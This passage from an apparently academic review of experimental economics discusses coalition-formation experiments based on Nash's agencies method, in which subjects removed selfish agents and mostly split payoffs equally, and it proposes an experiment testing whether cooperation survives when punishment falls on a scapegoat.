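The institutions in these experiments punish automatically, so the experiments test whether people will form a group but not whether they can hold it together unaided. *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to testing the second question, using repeated coalition play. It tested with people an idea from Nash's *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), which proposed describing cooperation as a series of steps in which one player accepts another as an agent.

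Three subjects played together for a fixed number of rounds. Some were stronger than others because the coalitions they could form were worth more. A subject could hand power to another, and the agent who ended up with it divided the coalition's payoff. An agent could take most of the money right away, but the others might choose somebody else in the next round.

The subjects mostly managed to cooperate. Strong agents often took more than an equal share in single rounds, but the differences over all the rounds were small, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80 percent of the groups. Subjects tended to remove selfish agents from power. This supports the idea that the prospect of future rounds restrains players, and that the others will act against a particular offender. It also suggests that repeated play can make payoffs more equal, whereas most of the bargaining models predict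 a lasting advantage for whoever moves first.

### Punishing one partner and sparing another

None of these studies tests a scapegoat plan. In the agencies experiment, the subjects punished a lone offender by removing an agent who had kept too much. The institutions of Kosfeld and colleagues punish every member who breaks the rules. Bos and Harrington assume a price war that hurts all the firms. The Indian and Malawian data concern the size of groups that can survive joint departures, but don't show how a village treats people who have left together.

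A direct test could use the four regions. Subjects would choose how much to clean up in each round, and any group of them could agree to a joint change that was binding for that round. The theory predicts that cooperation will last if the punishment falls on a scapegoat, but not if all four share it equally. *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2016) reports a bargaining experiment in which subjects can move whenever they like. That format would suit the negotiation stage because it doesn't fix in advance who may approach whom.

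The fairness results give a reason to doubt that people would follow such a plan without instruction. Subjects who vote down a profitable institution because one person would escape its rules might also object to sparing one of two equally guilty partners. They might accept this more easily if the scapegoat were chosen by a rule everyone knew beforehand, although the rule for the regions awkwardly punishes the partner who gained least from the breach.
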